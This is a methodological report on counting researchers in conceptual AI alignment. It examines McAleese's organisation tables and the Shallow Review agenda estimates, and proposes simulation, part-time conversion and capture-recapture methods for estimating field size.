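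For conceptual research, the more serious problem is that backcasting hides change inside an organisation. Each row applies one size and one category to every year of an organisation's past. If a group of ten once proved theorems and now runs experiments, the table shows ten experimenters in every year since it started. A theory group that shrank from 12 people to 4 appears as a steady 4. MIRI is listed at 10 FTEs every year until its row ends in 2024, so the table doesn't show how its research staff changed before then. A chart made this way can show when conceptual organisations opened and closed, but their sizes in between are an assumption.

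### Corrections from readers

Readers of the 2025 post found several errors. One noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and asked whether this was meant to separate the core team from hackathon volunteers. McAleese said it was a mistake and removed the duplicate. The corrected table lists Apart Research once, with 30 FTEs.

The table's footer gives 70 organisations and 645 FTEs, but the table's 69 rows add up to 629 FTEs. The post's text also uses 629, so the footer is probably left over from an earlier version. Using the footer's total would overstate the field by 16 FTEs, which is twice the size of the agent foundations category among active organisations.

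The 2022 post has a similar inconsistency. After readers commented, McAleese reduced the counts for CHAI from 30 to 25 and for MIRI from 15 to 10 in the main table, and replaced a row of 50 Alignment Forum contributors with the "Other" row of 80. The table he used for the growth model still has the old numbers and adds up to 237, compared with 277 for the main table.

Other readers thought the figures for the large companies were too low. One believed DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 in the table, and another was surprised that DeepMind and Anthropic had so few. McAleese replied that he had worked partly from the companies' research agendas and published output, and had tried to include teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might be undercounting staff at companies that had grown quickly.

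A commenter pointed out that McAleese had put the number of researchers in 2016 below 50 in his 2022 count, but now put it above 100. The revisions were consistently upward. With each new count, McAleese seemed to find people who had already been working in the field for years, and if so, the latest count must be missing people too. Based on the size of past revisions, the commenter suggested that the 2025 total was too low by 50 to 100%.

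McAleese said he revised the estimates because he had included more organisations and changed the backcasting rule. For 2016, the rule change seems to explain the whole revision. The 2025 table gives 108 under the constant rule and about 34 under growth from one, so the longer list alone would not have raised the old figure above 50. The difference the commenter measured therefore came mostly from the rule change.

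Counts still miss organisations that are only discovered later, and the 20 missing from the 2022 table can be used to estimate the size of the undercount. At their 2025 sizes, they would have added 143 FTEs to the 2022 total of 277, which is surely too many because several had only just started. Assuming each had grown from one FTE, they would have added about 52. The 2022 total was therefore too low by between 19% and 52%, less any of their staff already counted in the "Other" row. If the 2025 total of 604 is too low by the same proportion, it should be roughly 720 to 920.

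Those figures are rough and cover only organisations that McAleese had found by 2025. They also depend on the assumption that he was no better at finding organisations the second time, even though he had a longer starting list and used data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. An undercount of around a third seems more plausible than one of 100%, at least for organisations that describe their work as AI safety.

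Late discovery also tends to make the last year or two of any such chart look flatter than they were, because new groups need time to put up a website and be noticed. The constant rule gives 605 FTEs for 2024, counting organisations that closed that year as still active, and 604 for 2025. The table has only five organisations dated 2025, and McAleese published it in September of that year, so the apparent halt in growth may reflect new groups that had not yet been found.

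### Rival estimates

The 2022 post collects several earlier figures. A Vox article estimated that about 50 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2020, and a presentation estimated that fewer than 100 people worked on technical alignment in 2021. Two forum posts from 2022 gave estimates of 100 to 200 and about 150. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, multiplied about 10 groups by about 10 researchers each to get 100, up from about 30 in 2017.

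If these estimates are read in order, ending with McAleese's 300, the field appears to have grown sixfold in two years. Much of that increase must come from differences in how people were counted. Todd's multiplication leaves out anyone who works alone, while McAleese's 277 includes 80 people from outside the listed organisations. McAleese himself thought his figure might be higher than the others because he had included more organisations.

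The most widely repeated figure, 400 people, also comes from 2022. McAleese reached it by adding about 100 non-technical researchers, in areas such as policy and governance, to his 300 technical ones. In December of that year, 80,000 Hours raised its own estimate from 300 to 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000, and estimated that about three quarters of those people worked in technical research. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* excluded people still training for the field and machine learning engineers whose systems might help safety research but were not primarily designed for it.

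The two figures of 400 are not independent, because the 80,000 Hours figure is partly based on McAleese's table. For technical research, 80,000 Hours took the geometric mean of three estimates. A database called AI Watch gave 196 FTEs, an adapted version of a count by Gavin Leech that allowed for relevant academic work gave 580, and McAleese's table with minor changes gave 267.

$$(196\times 580\times 267)^{1/3}\approx 312$$

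The result therefore seems to support an estimate that is itself one of its three inputs. The spread between the inputs is also more informative than their average, since the highest is three times the lowest even though all describe the same field in the same year. The estimate with the most generous allowance for academics is the highest by a wide margin.

AI Watch, developed by Issa Rice, records people and the positions they have held, so converting its entries to FTEs takes a good deal of work. It lists 363 people under OpenAI, including some who have since left for Anthropic, whereas McAleese put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 20 FTEs in 2022 and 15 in 2025. Paul Christiano appears under ten organisations. Of the database's 9,061 positions, 8,928 have no subject and only 49 are labelled "technical research", and Rice warns that most positions lack start or end dates. The database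 was last updated in June 2024. It is useful for checking whether somebody ever worked at a given organisation, but adding up its rows would give a number several times too large.

A newer figure, from 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference*, puts the number of people researching AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". The footnote cites McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100, but that total includes 500 non-technical people, many of whom work on policy or advocacy. McAleese's count for technical research is about 600.

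There seems to be no equivalent table for 2026, so McAleese's September 2025 count is the latest organisation-by-organisation count of the whole field. It may already be well out of date if organisations have kept opening at the rate of the previous three years.

### Repeating the count

The most useful improvement would be to replace backcasting with dated evidence. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps old copies of many staff pages. For each year, an estimator can count the research staff listed on the copy nearest to a fixed date, such as 1 July. Filling in a missing year with a straight line between the two nearest counts still involves guessing, but much less than projecting today's number back to the founding year. This should work quite well for conceptual groups, because small nonprofits usually list everyone by name. It works badly for companies, which rarely publish the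 members of their safety teams.

Staff pages also include advisers, interns and people who left months ago, and they don't give hours. The estimator should therefore send each organisation the list of names and ask who was there on the chosen date, how many days a week each person worked, and how much of that time went into conceptual research. If asked only how many researchers they have, some organisations will give a headcount and others will give FTEs. The exchange over CHAI suggests that an insider's answer can differ from an outsider's guess by almost a factor of two.

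The founding year should be the year the safety work began, which for DeepMind and university groups may be years after the organisation itself started. The dates also need checking against older lists. For example, the 2025 table dates ACS, the research group in Prague, to 2023, but McAleese counted two people there in 2022.

When the estimator discovers another organisation, they should add it to every year it existed and publish the revised totals next to the original ones. Readers can then tell how much of an increase comes from hiring and how much from a longer list. It also helps to report growth separately for the organisations that appear in both years, as with the 17 above. All the totals and charts should come from a single table, so that correcting a row updates them all.

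Finally, each row needs a range, which the 2022 table has and the 2025 table lacks. McAleese added up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately and got 99 to 558. That is the right range only if every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the distance from the central estimate to either bound is roughly

$$W=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the same distance for row $i$. Applied to his table, this gives about 203 to 374. The truth is probably somewhere between the two ranges, because one person made all the guesses and his habits will have pushed many of them the same way. Neither range allows for organisations missing from the list.

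A conceptual subtotal depends more on the estimates for individual organisations than on any formula. McAleese estimated that the Alignment Research Center had 2 people in 2022, with a range of 2 to 5, and 4 people in 2025. The 2025 figure falls within the 2022 range, so it is no evidence that the group grew. Emailing the organisation would probably settle whether it did.

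## Counting researchers agenda by agenda

An agenda count assigns FTEs to lines of research instead of employers, so it includes people whom a list of organisations misses. For example, none of the groups in the 13-FTE definition works mainly on natural abstractions, but Arb Research names five people who do. An agenda count also lists UK AISI's debate theorists separately.

The main source of agenda-by-agenda figures is the series of Shallow Reviews published in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each edition estimates the FTEs behind most of its agendas, but comparing the theory totals across years can't show whether the number of theorists rose or fell.

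### How the reviewers found the agendas

Gavin Leech started the series in 2023 and included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently been working on. He used public documents and private correspondence where he could. He warned that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims and encouraged readers to point them out.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* started with the previous year's list and added work found by searching conference papers, preprints and every Alignment Forum post. The team read the 100 posts that ranked highest for novelty and for karma, the forum's system of votes. They spent about an hour on each entry, used only public information, and included work if it seemed relevant to them, a criterion they called "vibes".

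In 2025 Arb spent twice as long on each entry and collected more than 3,000 candidate links, partly by gathering all the papers by about 120 safety researchers. Ten friends in the field read the 80-page draft before the 50 specialists did. When an agenda seemed to have stopped or published nothing, Arb usually asked the people involved.

The three editions contain roughly 200, 300 and 800 links. Arb attributes the increase to both a more thorough search and growth in the field, but the reviews don't show how much each contributed. *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, puts the field's growth at around 20% a year but shows no calculation. McAleese had published his 21% figure three months earlier, so Arb's may not be independent of it.

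The 2025 edition covers work up to 30 November 2025 and came out that December, so a 2026 edition on the same timetable would not be due yet. Arb told a commenter that it was considering making the review "real-time rather than annual". That would keep it current, but anyone comparing years would need dated copies.

### What an FTE line contains

Gavin called his staff figures "full time employee" estimates, which, taken literally, would leave out part-timers. The later editions explain at length how the reviewers collected papers, but not how they estimated staff. They also don't specify whether someone who works on two agendas counts as half a person in each or a whole person in both.

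Counting methods seem to have varied between entries. The 2023 figure for interpretability at EleutherAI, a research group that grew out of an online community, is about 12 plus around 50 part-time volunteers, with the volunteers' hours not converted into full-time equivalents. For OpenAI's safety systems team, the 2024 edition lists 80 people, with the caveat that many of them work on blocking bad words and copyright violations.

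The largest entry is "iterative alignment", the ordinary training by which companies adjust a model's behaviour. The reviewers put it at about 1,000 FTEs in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024, and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025. The lower figure for 2025 probably doesn't mean that half of those engineers left within a year. Even that figure is close to the 604 FTEs that McAleese counted, organisation by organisation, for all of technical AI safety, so shares based on an agenda count and shares based on an organisation count can't be calculated from the same total.

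Some of the theory figures are better supported because people working on those agendas supplied them. In 2023 a member of the causal foundations group, which uses causal models to study agents, wrote that it had perhaps four to eight full-time researchers, depending on how one counted doctoral students' part-time work. Gavin promised to edit the group's entry, which now gives that range.

### Adding up the theory entries

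The table tracks every entry listed under Theory in any of the three editions except, for now, cooperation between AIs. "Moved" means the reviewers kept the agenda but put it under another heading, so its FTEs no longer count toward the total. A dash means the agenda had no entry of its own.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Open Agency Architecture (plans checked against a formal model of the world) | 5 | Moved | Moved |
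| Provably safe systems (actions that come with safety proofs) | 1 | Moved | Moved |
| Conjecture's cognitive emulation (AI limited to human-like reasoning) | 11 | Moved | Moved |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals (a fully formal goal for an AI) | 3 | 1–10 | – |
| Causal foundations | 4–8 | 1–10 | – |
| Hierarchical agency (agents made of smaller agents) | 4 | 1–10 | Moved |
| "Sharp left turn" (idealised goal-directed thinking) | 2 | – | – |
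| Shard theory | 4 | 1–10 | – |
| Boundaries (what separates an agent from its surroundings) | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| Disempowerment (formal definitions of losing power) | 2 | – | – |
| Performative prediction (forecasts that alter what they forecast) | 1 | – | – |
| Understanding optimisation (measuring how strongly a system optimises) | Blank | 1–10 | – |
| Behaviour alignment theory (proofs about how powerful AI would behave) | 3 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
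| ARC's theory team, later "heuristic explanations" | Blank | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 2 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Dovetail Research | – | 2 | – |
| Agent foundations, general entry | – | – | Blank |
| Tiling agents | – | – | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces (inferring an AI's goals whatever it runs on) | – | – | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | – | – | 5–10 |
| Other corrigibility | – | – | 1–10 |
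| **Total under Theory** | **45–49** | **13.5–85.5** | **14–73** |

The ranges for 2024 and 2025 both contain the whole 2023 range, so theory can appear to shrink, grow or barely change between 2023 and 2025, depending on which part of the ranges is compared. From the same entries, the lower ends fall by 69%, from 45 to 14, the upper ends rise by 49%, from 49 to 73, and the midpoints fall slightly, from 47 to 43.5.

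The 2023 total looks more precise than it was. Gavin gave single numbers for 13 of his 14 estimates, but he put question marks after six of them, and two after the figure for provably safe systems. The later teams mostly used ranges, and eight of the 11 theory entries in 2024 read 1–10, which may be a more honest way to record the same uncertainty.

Missing estimates count as zero when the figures are added up, so the totals are too low in a way that the ranges don't show. In 2023 the reviewers gave no figure for ARC's theory team or for work on understanding optimisation. In 2025 they gave none for general agent foundations, the most obviously conceptual entry on the list, and it is also blank in the table on Arb's website.

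Regrouping the agendas had a larger effect. In 2023 the Theory heading included Conjecture, Open Agency Architecture and provably safe systems, which together had 17 FTEs. A year later the reviewers listed Conjecture under "Safety by design" and the other two, combined into one agenda, under "Control the thing". Applying the 2024 headings to the 2023 figures reduces the Theory total from 45 to 49 FTEs to 28 to 32. In 2025 Arb rearranged the headings again, splitting and merging many agendas, and *Methodology* describes the new taxonomy as "specific to this year".

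The closure of MIRI's agent foundations team, which people often cite as evidence that conceptual work has declined, doesn't affect these sums because the team had no entry under Theory in 2023. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists the team in its "Graveyard" of inactive agendas and notes that some members carried on elsewhere.

### Adding cooperation between AIs

Whether work on cooperation counts depends on the definition, and including it raises the totals a good deal. The 2023 list had two entries for such work, the Center on Long-Term Risk with 15 FTEs and Conitzer's laboratory with 7, which bring that year's total to 67–71. In 2024 the reviewers put the Center at 10–50 and the laboratory at 1–10, and listed a third agenda, on representing more people's values, also at 10–50. Including all three brings the 2024 total to 34.5–195.5.

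Estimating headcount from brackets can distort trends. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2024 bracket has a midpoint of 30, so an estimator who used midpoints would conclude that the centre had doubled in a year. McAleese put it at 5 FTEs in 2025.

By 2025 the subject had its own section, "Multi-agent first", with six entries totalling 40–65 FTEs. Adding them to Theory gives 54–138 FTEs. But the entries overlap heavily. "Aligning what?" covers ways of aligning institutions, markets and cultures as well as single AIs. All ten people and organisations that Arb lists under it, including Richard Ngo, Jan Kulveit and Softmax, also appear under "Theory for aligning multiple AIs", so adding the two entries' FTEs may count some of the same working time twice.

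To count only theory, an estimator could add the 10 FTEs from "Theory for aligning multiple AIs" and leave out the other five entries, for a total of 24–83. Even this overcounts theory, because the entry includes experiments on language models.

### Following the same agendas

When a list changes between editions, the usual approach is to compare only the items that appear in every edition. The learning-theoretic agenda, behaviour alignment theory and natural abstractions are the three theory agendas with a figure in all three editions. Together they had 7 FTEs in 2023 and 5–23 in both 2024 and 2025. Including ARC, which had no figure in 2023, the total is 6–33 in both later years. The reviewers may have reassessed these groups in 2025 and found them unchanged, or simply copied the 2024 brackets. Either way, a group could have grown from two people to nine and stayed in the same bracket.

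Only the learning-theoretic agenda has a single number in each edition. The estimate rose from 2 to 3 and stayed there, while the list of named researchers grew from Vanessa Kosoy alone to Kosoy and one colleague, then Kosoy and two. Kosoy commented on the drafts of both later editions, so the figures probably come from someone who knew the group's size. This is decent evidence that the group grew by about one person.

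Matching by name works less well for behaviour alignment theory. In 2023 the entry named Marcus Hutter, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne. A year later it named five people, including John Wentworth, David Lorell and Elliott Thornley, and only Cohen remained from the first list. Gavin had mentioned Thornley's work in 2023, but only as related reading. The list grew at least partly because the reviewers defined the agenda more broadly.

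The matched agendas are also a poor sample of the rest, because they are the ones that lasted. Of the 16 agendas under Theory in 2023, only four were still under that heading in 2025. Some of the others wound down, such as the "sharp left turn" project, whose listed output for 2023 was already a post-mortem. Hierarchical agency continued under a different heading, and the causal group reappeared in a list of Google DeepMind's safety teams. Comparing only the matched agendas leaves out both the groups that closed and the new ones, which would account for most of any change.

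### Researchers who move between headings

Alex Altair, who studies agents and optimisation mathematically, appears in all three editions. In 2023 he was one of three people listed under "Understanding optimisation", which had no FTE figure. In 2024 his group, Dovetail, had its own entry with 2 FTEs. In 2025 Arb listed him and four Dovetail colleagues under "Agent foundations", which had no FTE figure. If blanks count as zero, the group adds 0, 2 and 0 FTEs to the totals for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

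The figure of 2 FTEs came from Altair himself. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, he supplied the group's new name and a missing colleague, and wrote that he would call its size "2, averaged throughout 2024". The reviewers made the changes. If the entry had instead used the range of 1–10 given for most neighbouring entries, the total for 2024 would be 12.5–93.5 FTEs rather than 13.5–85.5, a range 9 FTEs wider.

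The comment also helps explain the gap between this 2 and McAleese's 5 for 2025. The 2024 entry names five people, so an outsider counting names would get 5. Altair's phrase "averaged throughout 2024" suggests people came and went or worked part-time, which a staff page wouldn't show. The group may also have grown, since it ran a fellowship that Altair wrote up in 2025.

Other researchers appear under more than one heading in the same edition. The 2025 edition lists Abram Demski under agent foundations and tiling agents, Sam Eisenstat under agent foundations and natural abstractions, and Wentworth and Lorell under natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory. The nine entries under Theory name 41 people a total of 45 times.

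Duplicate names don't necessarily mean the FTEs are double-counted. Suppose Wentworth and Lorell both work full time and divide their weeks equally between their two agendas. Each agenda then receives 1 FTE from the pair, and the total of 2 is correct. If the reviewers counted both people in full under each agenda, they would contribute 4. The published figures don't show which method the reviewers used. With only four duplicates among 45 names, overlap is a minor problem within Theory, but it is much worse in the multi-agent section.

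Agenda counts also miss some people. Steven Byrnes was in the 2023 review but not in the first version of the next one, although he had been working on the same agenda all year. The reviewers restored him after he pointed this out in a comment. A researcher who hadn't noticed the omission would have appeared to have left. The 2024 edition also explicitly excludes exploratory research, or "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". A theorist can therefore think about a problem for two years without being counted, then appear to be a new recruit after publishing a statement of aims. This probably affects conceptual work more than empirical work, for the same reason that Arb mostly captures problems one can already write a paper about.

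### Adding ranges

As with McAleese's ranges, adding up the minimums and maximums separately gives a total range that is too wide. If each of the seven agendas with a range in 2025 independently had a one in ten chance of being near its maximum, the chance of all seven being near their maximums would be one in ten million.

A small simulation gives a more useful range. It picks a size for each agenda from its bracket, adds the sizes, and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the totals is the estimate. The estimator has to decide how likely each size is within a bracket, and this choice matters more than any other part of the procedure.

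One option is to treat every size from 1 to 10 as equally likely, which gives an average of 5.5. That seems too high. Six theory agendas had their own figure in 2023 and a 1–10 bracket in 2024, and their earlier figures were 3, 4–8, 4, 4, 3 and 2. With 6 for the one range, the average is 3.7. These were guesses too, but they suggest that groups in this bracket tend to be small. It fits them better to treat each doubling as equally likely, so that a group is as likely to have between one and two people as between four and eight. For an agenda with lower limit $L$ and upper limit $H$, the simulated size is

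$$X = L\left(\frac{H}{L}\right)^{U}$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. For a 1–10 bracket the average is then 3.9. In Python the whole calculation for 2025 takes a few lines:

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
low  = np.array([1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3])
high = np.array([10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 3])
u = rng.random((100_000, 8))
totals = (low * (high / low) ** u).sum(axis=1)
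print(np.percentile(totals, [5, 50, 95]))
```

Changing the first 8 to a 1 in the line that begins with `u` gives every agenda the same random number. This models the case where the reviewers' estimates were consistently too high or too low, which is plausible because one team assigned all the brackets.

| Method, 2025 theory entries | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the limits | 14 | – | 73 |
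| All sizes equally likely, independent errors | 33 | 44 | 54 |
| All doublings equally likely, independent errors | 24 | 33 | 45 |
| All doublings equally likely, errors all in one direction | 15 | 29 | 66 |

The square-root formula used earlier on McAleese's ranges gives about 32 to 55 here, almost the same as the second row. It has the same weakness, since it centres the estimate on the midpoint of every bracket.

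The agent foundations entry is blank and also needs an estimate. Dovetail might have had 2 to 5 FTEs; the low figure is Altair's for the previous year, and the high one is McAleese's. Adding 1 to 3 for people such as Thane Ruthenis, whom Arb names only under this entry, gives 3 to 8. This range is a guess, but it is better than counting the blank as zero. Including it brings the third row of the table to about 29 to 50.

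The lists of names provide a rough check on the range of 29 to 50 FTEs. The 41 people under Theory would make 41 FTEs if they all worked on it full time, but many clearly don't. Dovetail had five names and 2 FTEs, and in 2024 the boundaries agenda had five names and half an FTE. However, the lists, which Arb heads "Some names", are incomplete. Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote four of the outputs under agent foundations but is not among the eight people named there. On balance, the lower half of the range looks more believable than the upper half.

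Under the same assumptions, the simulation gives about 26 to 49 FTEs for the 2024 entries, leaving out the blank, compared with 24 to 45 for 2025. Subtracting the simulated 2024 totals from the 2025 totals gives a change between a fall of 19 FTEs and a rise of 12. This calculation assumes that the two lists cover the same areas, which they don't.

### Making two years comparable

An estimator who wants to detect a change should record people first and agendas second. The natural format is a grid with a row for each person and a column for each agenda, in which each cell holds the fraction of a full working year that the person spent on that agenda. If $f_{ia}$ is the fraction for person $i$ and agenda $a$, then the total and the check on it are

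$$N=\sum_i\sum_a f_{ia},\qquad \sum_a f_{ia}\le 1 \text{ for each person}$$

If someone works a normal full-time week and their row adds up to more than 1, some of their time has been counted twice. The agenda columns can change as often as the field does. If Arb merges two agendas, the estimator adds their columns together and the total stays the same. If Altair's work moves from optimisation to agent foundations, he is still counted as one person, under a new label.

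To fill in the grid, the estimator needs to ask the lead researcher of each agenda how many full-time equivalents worked on it, averaged over the year, and who they were. Altair answered most of this in a few words in a comment. The 2025 Theory section has only nine entries, so covering it takes nine emails. The estimator should also ask about the previous year, because one person will at least apply the same idea of what counts as working on the agenda to both years.

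The 2023 and 2024 lists need the same treatment before anyone compares them with a new one. The estimator should place each old entry under the current headings, keep the entries that Arb has since moved, and record a range for every blank. The grid should also include entries outside Theory that meet the definition of conceptual work, such as Byrnes's agenda in 2025. Arb listed it under "Safety by construction" at 1–5 FTEs, after two years at 1, and he was still the only person named.

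## Including independent, part-time and university researchers

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has only two rows that name an individual and count them as one FTE. They are for Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who together make up about 0.3% of the FTEs at active organisations. In McAleese's 2022 table, an "Other" row for people outside the listed organisations held 80 of 277 FTEs, or 29%. The 2025 table has no row for independent researchers, so the lower share probably doesn't mean that they left the field.

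This omission distorts a count of conceptual research more than a count of experimental research. Experiments on the largest models need a lot of computing power and often access that only the developer has. When OpenAI announced a grant for alignment research outside the big AI companies, it said that work that depends on its kind of models and computing power is often difficult for independent researchers, and that it wanted to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue elsewhere. Theorists mostly need time and someone to argue with, so they can work on a personal grant, in the evenings or in an ordinary university post, and may not appear on any AI safety organisation's staff page.

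Suppose 80 people still worked outside the listed organisations in 2025, and a quarter of them spent half their time on conceptual research. That would amount to 10 FTEs, which would add less than 2% to McAleese's total for active organisations but would increase the 13 FTEs at mainly theoretical organisations by about three quarters.

There seem to be no published figures for 2025 or 2026 on the number of independent conceptual researchers, their hours or the usual length of their grants. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026 on how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, lists the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind and a newly announced group called Sequent. It adds "some scattered people who work at universities or independently", followed by a line with only two question marks. One commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, but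 that figure includes people working on current models and doesn't count independent researchers separately.

### Collecting the names

No single list covers independent, part-time and university researchers, so an estimator has to combine several. Useful grant records include those of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects; Manifund, a platform that publishes its grants; and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

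| Source | Whom it finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grant records | Independents, and students between posts | A grant to a group may name only its leader |
| Alignment Forum authors | People who publish, paid or unpaid | Many already appear on a staff page |
| Fellowship and workshop rosters | Newcomers | Some leave soon afterwards, and many run experiments |
| University pages and paper authors | Academics and doctoral students | Hours are unknown |

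These records can also go out of date. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, has not posted a payout report for a long time, so a drop in the number of names listed there could just reflect late reporting.

McAleese used forum authors to estimate the number of researchers outside listed organisations in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, but his first attempt risked counting some people twice. A commenter checked eight authors of that year's top posts and concluded that four or five already belonged to organisations elsewhere in the table. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in roughly the previous six months and removed those who worked at a listed organisation. This gave an estimate of 80 people in the "Other" category, with a range of 15 to 150. The category included independents such as John Wentworth, students working on AI safety, and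 participants in programmes such as MATS.

The same researcher can appear under several names, so matching spellings won't find every duplicate. Arb Research lists one author as both "Diffractor" and Alexander Appel, and spells David Lorell's surname two ways. A researcher with several funders can also be counted more than once. Arb lists Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda at 3 FTEs, with four funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AISI and Coefficient Giving. Counting the group's three people once for each funder would give 12. The safest format is one row per person, with columns for every name, online handle, employer and grant.

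The word "independent" can also mislead. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant went to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, an international coalition that offers funding of up to £1 million. There, "independent" means outside the big AI companies, so the recipients can include whole university departments. The project has closed applications and is unlikely to run a similar round in 2026, although UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The project's list of recipients would be a good source of names, but each award may pay for several people or for a small part of one professor's time.

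### Setting a minimum

The combined list will include people who wrote one post and never returned, so the estimator needs to set a minimum level of activity, and that choice greatly affects the headcount. McAleese fitted a curve to how often Alignment Forum authors posted over six months, with about 80 people posting once, 16 twice and 6 three times. Extending the curve gives about 115 authors in total, so requiring at least two posts would remove 70% of them.

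Posts are a poor measure of activity for theorists anyway, since a proof can take a year. If someone posts at random moments, on average once a year, the chance that a six-month window contains none of their posts is

$$e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61$$

A two-year window would miss only 14% of such people, but it would also include anyone who left the field up to two years ago. A workable rule is to search two years of posts and grants, then keep the people who did at least one full-time month's worth of work in the year being counted. The estimator can check this from grant dates or by asking them.

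The minimum time someone must work on the subject to be counted affects the FTE total much less than the headcount. Thirty people who each work on it for an hour a week add 30 to the headcount but only 0.75 to the FTE total.

### Converting part-time work

The earlier definition of a researcher-year covers all these cases, but the estimator has to work month by month. If $h_{im}$ is the share of a full-time month that person $i$ spends on conceptual alignment in month $m$, then their contribution for the year is

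$$\text{FTE}_i=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{m=1}^{12}h_{im}$$

The table applies this to some invented entries.

| Entry | Calculation | Heads | FTE for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve full-time fellows for three months | 12 × 3/12 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Researcher whose full-time, nine-month grant starts on 1 July | 6/12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Professor with 40% of her time for research, half of it on alignment theory | 0.4 × 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
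| Doctoral student who spends 60% of a full working year on relevant chapters | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Programmer who proves theorems for five hours a week | 5/40 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 16 | 4.4 |

The fellows make up three quarters of the people counted and about two thirds of the FTEs. Their entry assumes that all 12 do conceptual work, which will rarely be true of a large training programme. The last three months of the grant fall in the following year. The professor spends half of her research time on alignment, but this is only a fifth of her working time, so using the share of her *research* that goes into alignment overstates her FTE.

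Adding up a researcher's entries from two sources can count the same work twice. For example, if a fellow's three-month stipend and six-month grant start on the same day and pay for the same full-time work, the fellow has done half a year of research, but the entries add up to three quarters of a year. If the grant starts when the fellowship ends, three quarters is correct. Recording dates as well as lengths resolves most such cases.

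McAleese meant to count FTEs, but the 80 in "Other" seems to be a count of names. According to the commenter who noticed the duplicates, MATS had about 31 fellows that summer. If all of them were among the 80 and each worked full time for three months, they contributed 7.75 researcher-years, not 31. Correcting this would reduce the row from 80 to about 57, before allowing for part-time students. The number of fellows on his list is unknown, so 57 only indicates how large the error could be.

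Many grant records list an amount but no duration. A $40,000 grant supports a researcher for half a year if they live on $80,000 a year, and for almost ten months if they live on $50,000. Asking recipients is more accurate than guessing their salaries, and a survey of weekly hours could supply an average for those who don't reply.

### Estimating who is on neither list

Even a careful search will miss people. The overlap between two lists of names can be used to estimate how many, much as ecologists estimate the size of a wild animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second batch later and count how many already have marks.

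Suppose one list has 40 conceptual researchers and another has 30, with 15 people on both. Half of the second list also appears on the first. If the second list is a fair sample of the field, then the first list contains about half of the field, which must have about 80 people. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the lengths of the lists and $m$ for the number of people on both, this is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

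$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{40\times 30}{15}=80$$

The formula tends to come out slightly too high when the lists are short, and it fails altogether if nobody is on both. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1=\frac{41\times 31}{16}-1\approx 78$$

The two lists contain 55 different people, so the corrected estimate implies that about 23 are missing. The usual standard error is

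$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)(n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}}$$

which here is about 10.5, giving a 95% interval of roughly 58 to 99. This allows only for luck in who happens to be on each list.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other, and that everyone has the same chance of being listed. Neither assumption holds in conceptual alignment. A well-known researcher gets grants, posts often and runs workshops, while someone working alone may do none of these.

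Suppose a hypothetical field has 100 people, 20 of whom are well known. Each well-known person has a 90% chance of being on each of the two lists, and each of the other 80 has a 20% chance.

| | Actual number | Expected on each list | Expected on both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known people | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 16 | 3.2 | 80 |
| Both groups combined | 100 | 34 | 19.4 | 60 |

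The formula gives the right answer within each group, but when the groups are combined it gives an estimate of only 60 people instead of 100. This is because the famous names create a large overlap between the lists, which makes both look more complete than they are. Splitting the lists by seniority or type of post before applying the formula removes some of this error. The estimate will still miss people who have no chance of being on any list, such as someone who works unpaid and shares drafts only with friends.

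Other pairs of lists overlap too little. University employees seldom need a living grant, so a list of personal grants would share very few names with a list of professors, and the estimate would be far too high. With lists of 40 and 30 and only two matches, Chapman's formula gives 423. Missed duplicates also raise the estimate, because one person listed under two names is counted as two people.

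### A trial on two public lists

The 2025 review by Arb Research lists enough names for a rough trial calculation. Most agendas in it have a list headed "Some names" and a separate list of outputs with their authors. The calculation, which is new to this report, covers eight of the nine Theory entries and omits high-actuation spaces for lack of author names.

The first list contains 33 people. The second contains 43 authors, counting only those Arb names (often just the first author of a paper) and leaving out the people credited with a forum tag page. Sixteen people are on both lists, including Abram Demski, Kosoy and Wentworth, so

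$$\hat N=\frac{34\times 44}{17}-1=87$$

with a 95% interval of about 64 to 110. There are 60 different names on the two lists, so about 27 theorists would be on neither. Matching Appel to his online handle was worth five or six people: treating the two names as different would have raised the estimate to about 93.

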